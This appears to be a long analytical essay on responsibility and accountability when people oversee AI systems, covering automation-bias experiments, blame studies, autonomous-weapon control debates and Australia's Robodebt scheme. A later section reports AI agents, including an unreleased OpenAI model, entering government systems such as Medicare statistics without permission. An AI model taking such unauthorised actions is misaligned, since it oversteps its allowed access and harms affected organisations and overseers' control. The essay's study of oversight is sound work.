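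For half the students, the defective and intact items overlapped heavily, which made them hard to tell apart by eye. Every student worked with two systems. The more accurate one flagged 87 per cent of defective items and 13 per cent of intact ones, and the less accurate one flagged 69 and 31 per cent. Students completed 100 trials with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice, and learned after each trial whether they had been right. They then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

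| Items to judge by eye | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rated responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured shares are close to the predictions in two of the four conditions and somewhat above them in a third. They differ most in the second row, where students who could hardly judge the items themselves worked with an accurate system. These students should have followed the system almost always, but they trusted their own judgement too much. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the indicator.

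In a second experiment, 30 other students all had the hard task and the accurate system. The model again predicted too small a share for them, 12 per cent when they took 43 per cent. These students also used a version of the system that its imaginary designers had tuned to catch nearly every defect, but it also flagged 65 per cent of intact items. They relied on this version much less, as the model predicts for people who weigh errors differently from the designers, and their share rose to 85 per cent, compared with a predicted 73 per cent.

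Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares across the six conditions. That is impressive, but it shows only that the averages rose and fell together, and they could still have differed in size. The correlation is also based on just six pairs of averages.

Students' feelings of responsibility followed their measured shares fairly closely, but depended mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. A caseworker might likewise feel responsible because she has heard that the system is unreliable, even if she approves everything it recommends.

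### How many errors reviewers catch

A high share is useful only if the reviewer catches errors. Douer and Meyer do not report a detection rate, but the students' average thresholds in the second experiment imply one. With the accurate system tuned to their own priorities, students would have corrected about 31 per cent of its errors and reversed about 7 per cent of its correct classifications. The system misclassified 13 of every 100 items, so students would have fixed about four errors and introduced about six.

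An ideal reviewer with the same poor view of the items would have corrected only about 7 per cent of the errors, but she would have reversed fewer than 1 per cent of the correct classifications. She would therefore have fixed slightly more than she spoiled. When the machine has better information than the reviewer, she can't catch many of its errors without reversing an even larger number of correct classifications. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help, but giving her information that the machine lacks would.

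If caseworkers in design A performed at the students' rates, about 620 of the 2,000 families would keep their income, but the agency would also keep paying about 2,500 others who did not qualify. An agency might accept that if it cares much more about wrongly stopping payments than about wrongly continuing them. This is only an illustration, since caseworkers see different evidence from the students and nobody has shown that they perform at these rates.

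The students erred in the opposite direction from automation bias, probably because they had nothing else to do, had to look at every item, and saw from immediate feedback that the system was sometimes wrong. A caseworker rarely learns that she approved a mistake unless the family appeals. She also sees fewer errors, one in twenty instead of about one in eight, and does the work for months instead of an hour or so. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias when personnel staff use AI to select applicants, suggests another reason reviewers may check too little. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with others, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine.

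### Whom observers blame

The evidence so far concerns people doing the task, but accountability depends more on how others, such as managers, courts and the public, judge them. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) looked for a gap between these two kinds of responsibility at an Israeli dairy. When an alert indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alert while the tank still contains milk.

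The alerts are nevertheless right 99.975 per cent of the time, while operators estimate their own chance of knowing a tank's state at 90 per cent. Checking a tank delays production and costs about 750 shekels, while flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,000. On these figures, the best policy is to obey every alert. An operator who does so has a share of zero, because the alerts determine everything he does.

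The researchers told five employees with different jobs about an operator who obeyed a false alert, and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the man bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible, and the production worker took a similar view. In another version, the operator checked the alert, found it was right and delayed production by 15 minutes. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

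Five answers are weak evidence, and Douer and colleagues call them anecdotal. The managers' answers were also more reasonable than the calculated share of zero suggests. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. A telephone call would have exposed the false alert, but the calculation includes only two options for the operator, obeying the alert or climbing up to look. Douer and colleagues add that their earlier laboratory work found the same tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself. But in Douer and Meyer's own account of the two experiments described above, students rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own.

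Larger experiments use short written stories, mostly about cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether person or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, participants blamed the person more than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies.

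The evidence for that gap is weaker than the title suggests. The gap shrank to about 4 points in a third study, where the car had to hit either one person or five, and to under 3 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

A second result from Awad and colleagues is more directly relevant to in-the-loop oversight. Participants gave the car and its maker a combined average blame rating of 75.6 when a fully automated car caused the death, but only 59.5 when a human back-up driver had also failed to act. Some of that drop may be reasonable because the second story contains an additional mistake. But when both the main driver and the back-up had failed, the rating was still lower with a person as back-up (57.2) than with a machine (68.0). The main driver was a machine that did exactly the same thing in both of these stories, so having a person as the back-up reduced the blame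 on the company and its car by about 11 points.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) found a similar shift for supervisors. Participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. The reverse was true of every other party that the law might hold liable. This supports the fourth mechanism, in which vendors and managers blame the approver, because it suggests that outsiders partly accept the excuse.

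In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 participants read about a person or a machine driving alone, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. Machines therefore seem to have received less blame in Awad and colleagues' studies because a person was there to take some of it, not simply because people are lenient towards machines.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no general bias against the human. Their three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medicine and military decisions in which the person and the machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed people and machines equally for doing so. But the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The lack of a general bias, together with the shrinking gap in Awad and colleagues' later studies, makes it doubtful that people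 reliably blame the human more than the machine. It is better established that blaming the human reduces the blame left for others.

People can hold an AI more responsible without holding the human less responsible by the same amount. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants read about a crash in a car with an AI assistant. They rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible when the assistant was active than when it was switched off. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a comparable shift for a legal decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios told participants how much authority the human had, so it isn't surprising that their ratings followed it.

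These ratings create a practical problem for accountability. An AI system cannot explain itself to a tribunal or lose its job, so someone else must still answer for whatever responsibility people assign to it. Studies of this kind typically let participants blame the user, the machine or its maker, but not a named director. Participants might assign blame differently if the story also included a person who had publicly accepted the duty to answer for the system.

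### Does blame follow contribution?

The blame people receive follows their contribution only loosely. When people work with a system and see the results, they feel responsible roughly in line with their influence. Observers also assign a person less responsibility when a machine does more of the work. But observers respond strongly to who made a mistake and what someone's role was, and they can blame a person who had almost no influence. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports this for drivers who could not reasonably have avoided the crash. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, which covers seven experiments with 2,668 participants, people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither controlled the vehicle. Taking a person out of the loop may therefore not be enough to stop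 others from blaming them.

It can be fair to blame people for more than they contributed. A caseworker who approves every recommendation unread contributes nothing to the decisions, but that may be what she did wrong. The same is true of the safety driver in Tempe, who had a duty to watch the road. Contributing little excuses someone only if she could not reasonably have contributed more.

Comparing predicted with measured shares can help show whether the caseworker or the design of the job is at fault. Suppose a caseworker's measured share is 0.08. If a good caseworker with the same files and five minutes would also reach only 0.08, the job leaves little room for judgement and the agency should question whoever designed it. If a good caseworker would reach 0.29, this one may have neglected her duty, though an inspector would still need to check which decisions she changed. The model's prediction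 is for a reviewer who never tires or runs out of time, so the agency would have to base the standard on people doing the real job.

Even this comparison concerns averages, but a family wants to know about one decision. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that the original share cannot determine responsibility for a single past event, and they propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person instead of the machine. The other assesses how reasonable her action was, given what she knew, by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best available action.

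In their example, the probability of a problem is 72 per cent based on the alarm alone and 1 per cent based on the operator's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent, so she dismisses the alarm, but the problem turns out to be real. By the first measure, she supplied 79 per cent of the information behind the decision, but by the second, her action scores 1, which means it was fully reasonable.

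The second measure is less precise than it looks because it depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff turns a score of 0.78 into 0.61, even though the choice is the same. But separating influence from reasonableness is sensible, and an inspector could do it without the mathematics. She would need to know what the caseworker saw, what the system recommended and how serious each kind of error would be.

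## Can responsibility stay clear when nobody approves each action?

In design B, no caseworker looks at the family's file before the payment stops. An inspector who wants to know why it stopped has to ask the director, who set the rules months earlier and has never heard of the family. Writers disagree about whether someone in the director's position can be properly responsible for such an outcome, and most of their debate concerns weapons. Wood argues that such a person can be responsible, even in the difficult case of a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch.

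### Wood's argument

Wood's first premise is that machines do not decide anything. A weapon takes in sensor readings and produces an output by a fixed or probabilistic procedure. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to worry about machines deciding who lives and who dies, because a human made any decision that led to a strike.

This premise rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't show that any human can be blamed instead. Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap arises because people cannot predict or control what some machines do, and that could be true even of a process that makes no decisions. Wood's argument therefore depends on his second premise, that people can control the process well enough beforehand.

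The simplest way to limit what a weapon can do is through its hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Deployers can also choose the place and time of the attack and program the weapon to switch itself off after an hour. They can set targeting parameters too, such as which sensors must agree before the weapon fires, the minimum confidence required for a match, and which markings identify objects it must never strike.

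Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A deployer who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed.

Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 10 bulldozers by day, and the weapon attacks all of them. One target in three is a bulldozer. If all the tanks but only one bulldozer are still there at night, the figure falls to one in 21. The deployer can therefore make the weapon much less likely to hit a bulldozer by launching at night, even though it is no better at recognising them. She can also state before the launch roughly what risk she is accepting.

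The third premise is that a competent deployer who narrows the outcomes in this way extends her will through the weapon, so its actions remain hers. If she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon that can do so, she has willed each of those strikes, although she never saw the vehicles. If the weapon hits a bulldozer despite her precautions, Wood thinks she was still in control, because she knew this might happen. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. The soldier can't be sure that no civilians are inside, but nobody would say that he has no control over the grenade.

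Wood therefore separates control over a tool from control over its results, which is never complete. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. This distinction is the part of the argument most useful for accountability, because after a bad strike an investigator can ask whether the deployer chose the place, time and settings with proper care. The deployer is accountable, and most of the evidence dates from before the launch.

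### The policy loop and the firing loop

Sean Welsh distinguishes between setting a weapon's rules (the policy loop) and carrying them out (the firing loop). Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop to have meaningful control, but can stay out of the firing loop.

At the benefits agency, the director works in the policy loop. She might allow the system to stop a payment only if two separate records show the same undeclared income, and to stop no more than 200 payments a day. Design A adds a person to the firing loop, where the system applies her rules to one family at a time.

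The policy loop usually leaves better evidence. The director can spend weeks on a rule, test it on old cases, consult lawyers and write down her reasons, while a caseworker has less than five minutes for each file. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a formal document for this purpose, the advance control directive. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which a patient states what treatment she would accept if she later became unable to decide. A commander would similarly authorise a system's actions in advance for situations that will move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow attentively.

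Such a document would show an inspector who authorised what, and on what conditions. But the medical comparison is limited, because a patient's directive concerns her own body, while a commander's or a director's mainly affects other people, who haven't agreed to it. Their directives can show who authorised an action without showing that this person had the right to authorise it.

### Why an approver can have less control

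Wood distinguishes will-extending systems, which a person uses to achieve what she has decided she wants, from will-offloading systems, which she lets decide for her. His main example of a will-offloading system is software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets to a human analyst. Although this software cannot fire at anything, Wood thinks it can weaken human control more than a weapon that operates alone does.

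This is because the person who launches an autonomous weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits beforehand, since she cannot do so later. The analyst receives a recommendation first, and it influences everything she thinks afterwards. She may also believe, perhaps correctly, that the software has taken more information into account than she could. If she defers to it often enough, she ends up simply approving whatever it recommends. Wood concludes that people who do this have no meaningful control, even though a human makes every final choice.

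The same can happen in design A. The caseworker sees "stop payment" before she opens the file, and she has 89 other cases that day. The agency may also have taken less care over the rules because it expected her to catch mistakes, in which case nobody has thought hard about the rules or the family.

Wood considers the objection that people who introduce recommendation software also set its parameters, and so extend their will through it. He replies that the cases differ in kind, because the weapon's user makes the decision herself while the analyst receives one. This reply is unconvincing because it compares a careful deployer with a careless analyst. A deployer who keeps all the manufacturer's settings has also offloaded her will, and an analyst who studies the evidence before looking at the recommendation has not. Wood accepts that design and training affect how people use recommendation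 software, and he presents the distinction as only a first look.

The distinction is more useful for describing how people use a system than for classifying systems. An inspector could apply it to both designs by asking what the person had decided before the system produced its output, and why. The director in design B should have an answer because her job was to set the rules, but many caseworkers in design A would not have one.

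### What the argument assumes

Wood assumes that the people who develop and use these systems act in good faith and try to obey the law. He sees little point in discussing which rules to have for people who would ignore them. This assumption is reasonable for a paper about whether control is possible, but less so for accountability, which exists partly to deal with bad faith. The power to demand documents matters most when someone has something to hide. In design B, the director and her staff hold most of the information about how the system performs, and there are no caseworkers who might notice a problem.

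The argument also requires the deployer to be competent. Wood says that launching a weapon doesn't amount to control unless the deployer knows it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. If she doesn't, she isn't the author of the result in his sense, but she may be to blame for not refusing to use a weapon she didn't understand, or her superiors may be to blame for giving it to her. If she reasonably relied on false test results, the manufacturer may be to blame instead. The deployer, her superiors and the manufacturer can then each blame someone else, as in design A.

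Wood excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, because people could not be sure they would still behave as they did in tests. He also thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time. A benefits system that runs across a whole country for years far exceeds such limits. Even if the system does not learn, the world around it changes. A rule that worked when most people had steady jobs may fail when many of them work irregular shifts, so the director would need to repeat her tests.

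The outcomes must also be foreseeable, at least in outline. Wood compares unpredictable systems to fragmentation grenades, whose fragments can't be predicted exactly but stay within a known radius. A director doesn't fully know what she has authorised if she knows that one recommendation in twenty is wrong but not whether the errors fall evenly on everyone or mostly on, say, people with two part-time jobs.

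### The case for human control over individual attacks

Human Rights Watch argues that control from the policy loop alone is not enough. In a passage that Wood quotes, it demands control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" and says that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the reasons in more detail in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. One reason is the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take all feasible precautions. Battlefields change in ways that planners did not expect, and systems based on machine learning can make mistakes that a human would easily notice. Another reason is human dignity, which they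 believe requires humans, not machines, to make decisions about people's lives.

Their remaining reason is accountability. After an unlawful strike, suspicion might fall on the commander, the people overseeing the operation, the manufacturer, the programmers or those who reviewed the weapon before use. Each could argue that their role was limited, or that the system was complex or behaved unpredictably. International criminal law also requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. So perhaps nobody would be guilty of an act that would be a war crime if a soldier had committed it.

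Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve as a "catalyst for accountability", and elsewhere they describe the human as an "accountability attractor". In their view, a person who approves a particular attack, knowing what the target is, has the knowledge and intention that courts look for. If the attack is unlawful, a court can hold that person responsible.

An operator who is meant to be an accountability attractor can easily become a moral crumple zone if she lacks the means to make a real decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly anticipate this, since they want states to train operators in the limits of their weapons and designers to make systems that give understandable information and reasons for their suggestions. But training and clearer information don't give operators more time. The air defence crews that Bode and Watts studied received plenty of blame but couldn't give a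 good account of what had gone wrong.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also criticise the "wider loop", an approach they associate with the Netherlands, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They consider it too permissive because it helps little with targets of opportunity, which nobody identified during planning, and leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, even among civilians. This objection applies directly to Wood's anti-tank weapon. Its deployer knows what kind of vehicle it will attack and in which area, but not which vehicles it will find.

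They do not demand the same control over every weapon, however. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can abort.
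5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are their default. Level 3 may be enough if planners have already identified the target, or if a person confirms that no civilians are in the area. Level 4 may be acceptable for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. They reject level 5 altogether.

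On this scale, the benefits agency's design A would be at level 3, because the system proposes a decision and the caseworker approves it. Design B would be at level 5, or at level 4 if someone watches the system and can stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore normally consider even design A's approval too weak for a weapon. People who want a human to decide each case may not get that from an approval button.

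### Is the demand a ban in disguise?

Wood replies that control over individual attacks is presented as a condition for using autonomous weapons, but amounts to a ban because no fully autonomous weapon could meet it. The requirement would also forbid systems that few people object to, such as defences that must destroy an incoming missile faster than a human can react. Taken literally, it could even forbid ordinary weapons that split into several warheads, if each warhead counts as a separate attack. Wood notes that the law of war uses "attack" more broadly, for operations that can include many strikes.

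The reply works against the broadest versions of the demand for individual control, but it shows only what the demand would rule out. Good reasons for individual control may also be good reasons for a ban, and Human Rights Watch openly says it wants one. The reply is weaker against Amoroso and Tamburrini, who designed their exceptions so that existing missile defences could stay in use under human supervision.

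The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept less human control over attacks on known targets because humans have already chosen the target at the planning stage. They therefore concede an important part of Wood's case, that a person can really decide on a particular attack in advance. The remaining dispute is over how much can change between the decision and the strike. Very little will change while a missile flies for two minutes over open sea towards a known warship, but a lot may change while a weapon searches for several hours near a town, in which case the deployer will hardly have decided to attack the thing it hits.

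### Robodebt

Australia removed individual review on a large scale in a scheme later known as Robodebt, which Cabinet approved as part of the 2015–16 budget. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would assign her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The scheme could then demand repayment of benefits she had been entitled to.

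The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with its victims for $1.2 billion in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began work in 2022 and published its findings in July 2023. It held 46 days of hearings and heard 115 witnesses, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

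The commission called the Robodebt scheme crude, cruel and illegal. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that in one phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Debt notices based on wrong data went out without anybody reviewing them. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the commission's basic message to be that a human should have been in the loop.

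The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, explanations in plain language, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to audit such systems. None of these measures requires a person to approve each decision, and most would strengthen control of the whole system.

Approval alone also probably would not have prevented the harm. A caseworker who saw only the averaged income, and whose managers told her that averaging was lawful, would probably have approved the debt. A compliance officer who phoned the woman or asked for her payslips would have learned that she was out of work. That job had included investigating discrepancies and contacting people, so when the government removed it, people lost the investigation that could have protected them as well as the approval.

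Robodebt meets some of Wood's conditions well. The system did not learn while it ran, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission describing it as extremely rigid. Anyone who understood the averaging could have predicted that it would produce false debts for people with irregular incomes. On Wood's view, the people who chose the rule and kept using it were therefore responsible. The failures were of good faith and competence. The scheme shows that advance control can make officials responsible for a result without ensuring that they use that control well.

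### Who answered for Robodebt

It took a long time to establish which officials had to answer for the scheme. The commission criticised Kathryn Campbell, former head of the department that ran it, for taking no real action when she received information that income averaging was illegal. In a sealed chapter, the commission also referred several people to other authorities. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve officials, including Campbell and another former department head, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

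Six of the sealed referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission on 6 July 2023. Eleven months later, the Commission announced that it would not investigate them, essentially because an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). It then opened an investigation in April 2025.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) sets out the findings, released in March 2026, that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It found that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. It cleared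 the other four of corrupt conduct. They included the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister, according to AAP's *'Grossly disappointing'*.

Nobody will be prosecuted as a result of this investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use important admissions that people made to the investigators. The findings came about eleven years after the conduct for which Withnell was found corrupt, and nearly three years after the referral. The agency had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She told AAP that the decision not to seek criminal charges was "grossly disappointing".

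Robodebt is weak evidence that accountability becomes clear once nobody approves individual decisions. There was no caseworker to blame, and the anti-corruption investigation looked in the right places, such as the Cabinet proposal and the dealings with the Ombudsman. But the people responsible for the policy could still blame one another. One department had designed and run the scheme while another was responsible for social security policy, and officials in one misled officials in the other. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that ministers can also avoid responsibility by saying that nobody advised them of a problem.

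Design B would have prevented some of this by naming one director beforehand and giving auditors access to the system. But the director might have left her job before anybody asked her to explain. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner can investigate former heads of agencies. Without such a power, a named director can escape at least some of the consequences by resigning.

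Australia has since tried an arrangement for aged care that gives assessors even less authority than design A gives the caseworker. Assessors collect information about an older person, and a tool that became mandatory in November 2025 classifies the person's eligibility for funding. The assessors cannot override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, and that the Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement. An assessor who visits the person but must accept the tool's classification may look responsible for a result she considers wrong.

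### OpenAI's agents in Australia

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody had approved the individual actions. The Australian incidents are a useful test because the company responsible had to explain itself publicly within a few months.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company said no personal health records or sensitive data were involved. After Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public,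 the company apologised in a 28 September post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, he said that staff had considered the breach a technical matter and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also described new monitoring and promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident.

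Anthropic, whose agents had entered other organisations' systems, was among the other companies that gave evidence. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

The consequences so far are mainly political. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that on 12 October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from its own review and accepted all of them, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's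 findings, so the public still has only part of the explanation.

The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarises a Guardian report. It will consider a new criminal offence for developers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm their model caused. None of these reports mentions a fine or a prosecution over the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, at the time of the October hearing, the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law.

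OpenAI answered much sooner than the officials behind Robodebt. Kwon appeared less than four months after the breach and did not blame an individual operator. OpenAI had built, trained and run the model itself, so it had no separate vendor or customer to pass the question to. This fits the claim that accountability can be clearer without a person approving each action, although we can't tell from one case how much the absence of an approver mattered.

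The case fits Wood's theory less well. OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed the websites in unauthorised ways, and presented the breach as unintentional. The models therefore did not extend anybody's will in Wood's sense, yet OpenAI still accepted that it had to answer for what they did. An organisation can be accountable for a system because it runs the system and cannot plausibly disown it. An apology from the company does not settle the harder question of whether any person there is morally responsible.

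OpenAI's accountability also depended heavily on its own disclosure. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed the agency. A human approver would at least have known what the system was about to do, even if she failed to stop it. Without an approver, outsiders need another way to find out, which is why the proposals for mandatory reporting and resident experts matter. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had reported another incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. The first email about the Medicare breach came twelve weeks after it happened.

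## What does it mean for a system to track human reasons?

Wood holds that people control a system if it carries out what they decided beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set a stricter standard that requires both tracking and tracing. They base these conditions on two older theories, one about moral responsibility and one about knowledge.

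### Guidance control

The theory of responsibility comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which deals with ordinary human actions. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. This requires that her decision process be her own and that it respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, she would recognise it and act on it in a fair range of cases.

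Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that she ought to help a person in the street and still be unable to leave the house. Her decision process does not respond to reasons, so it would be unfair to blame her. Whether a process responds to reasons depends on what the person would do in other circumstances, but she doesn't need the power to bring those circumstances about. They only help to describe the process she actually used, just as we call a glass fragile because it would break if dropped.

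A person's decision-making process is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must believe, with good grounds, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she knowingly chose that method. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons, but the process isn't her own because somebody else put it there.

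Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of guidance control to machines. Some philosophers think that human decision processes can include tools as well as brains. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the process by which a person acts, and the requirements of guidance control apply to the person and the system together.

### Tracking the truth

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but such a belief can be true by luck. Suppose you see Roger Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final against Rafael Nadal, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play while you were making coffee, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play then resumes and Federer wins. Your belief is true and justified, but you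 did not know that he had won.

Nozick adds two conditions to true belief:

- If Federer had not won, you would not believe that he had.
- If Federer had won, even in somewhat different circumstances, you would believe that he had.

You fail the first condition because the old footage would have convinced you no matter who won the new match. A working thermometer meets both conditions because its reading would differ if the room were warmer or colder.

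The same conditions apply to a machine that reports whether children are present at a military target. It tracks that fact if it would report children when they are there and not when they aren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the machine to be perfect, and people have to decide how reliable it must be for a particular purpose.

A machine can also give right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in which a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the program learned to detect snow. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

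A low error rate at the benefits agency could hide the same fault. Suppose the system has learned that people who don't answer letters have usually found work, so it stops their payments and is right 95 per cent of the time. But claimants in hospital don't answer letters either, and a postal strike that delayed the letters could sharply raise the error rate within weeks. The director's ceiling on errors would not reveal the fault until that happened.

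Robodebt had a fault of this kind. Its averaging produced the same figure for someone who earned a steady wage all year as for someone who earned the same total before claiming benefits. The figure therefore did not show which of them had worked while on benefits.

### Following reasons as well as facts

A weapon could detect children perfectly and attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require dual tracking, in which the system follows both the relevant facts and the relevant human moral reasons. If a change in the facts gives people a reason to call off an attack, the system's behaviour must change too. They compare a system that lacks dual tracking to a person acting under the influence of a powerful drug. The person's mind causes the behaviour but lacks the rational control that responsibility requires.

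Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly expects rain has only a motivating reason. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's concern people's ability to recognise good reasons. If a caseworker at the benefits agency wrongly believes that a claimant has a job, a system that stops the payment on her instruction tracks her motivating reason but not the normative reasons that apply to the case.

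### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she is still responsible if she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this example from one person's earlier and later actions to cases with many people and partly autonomous machines. For example, many aircraft have a system that steers them away from a collision. A pilot should check before flying that her equipment will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she could have checked and didn't, her responsibility for a later collision can trace back to that omission. But she also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers therefore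 have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

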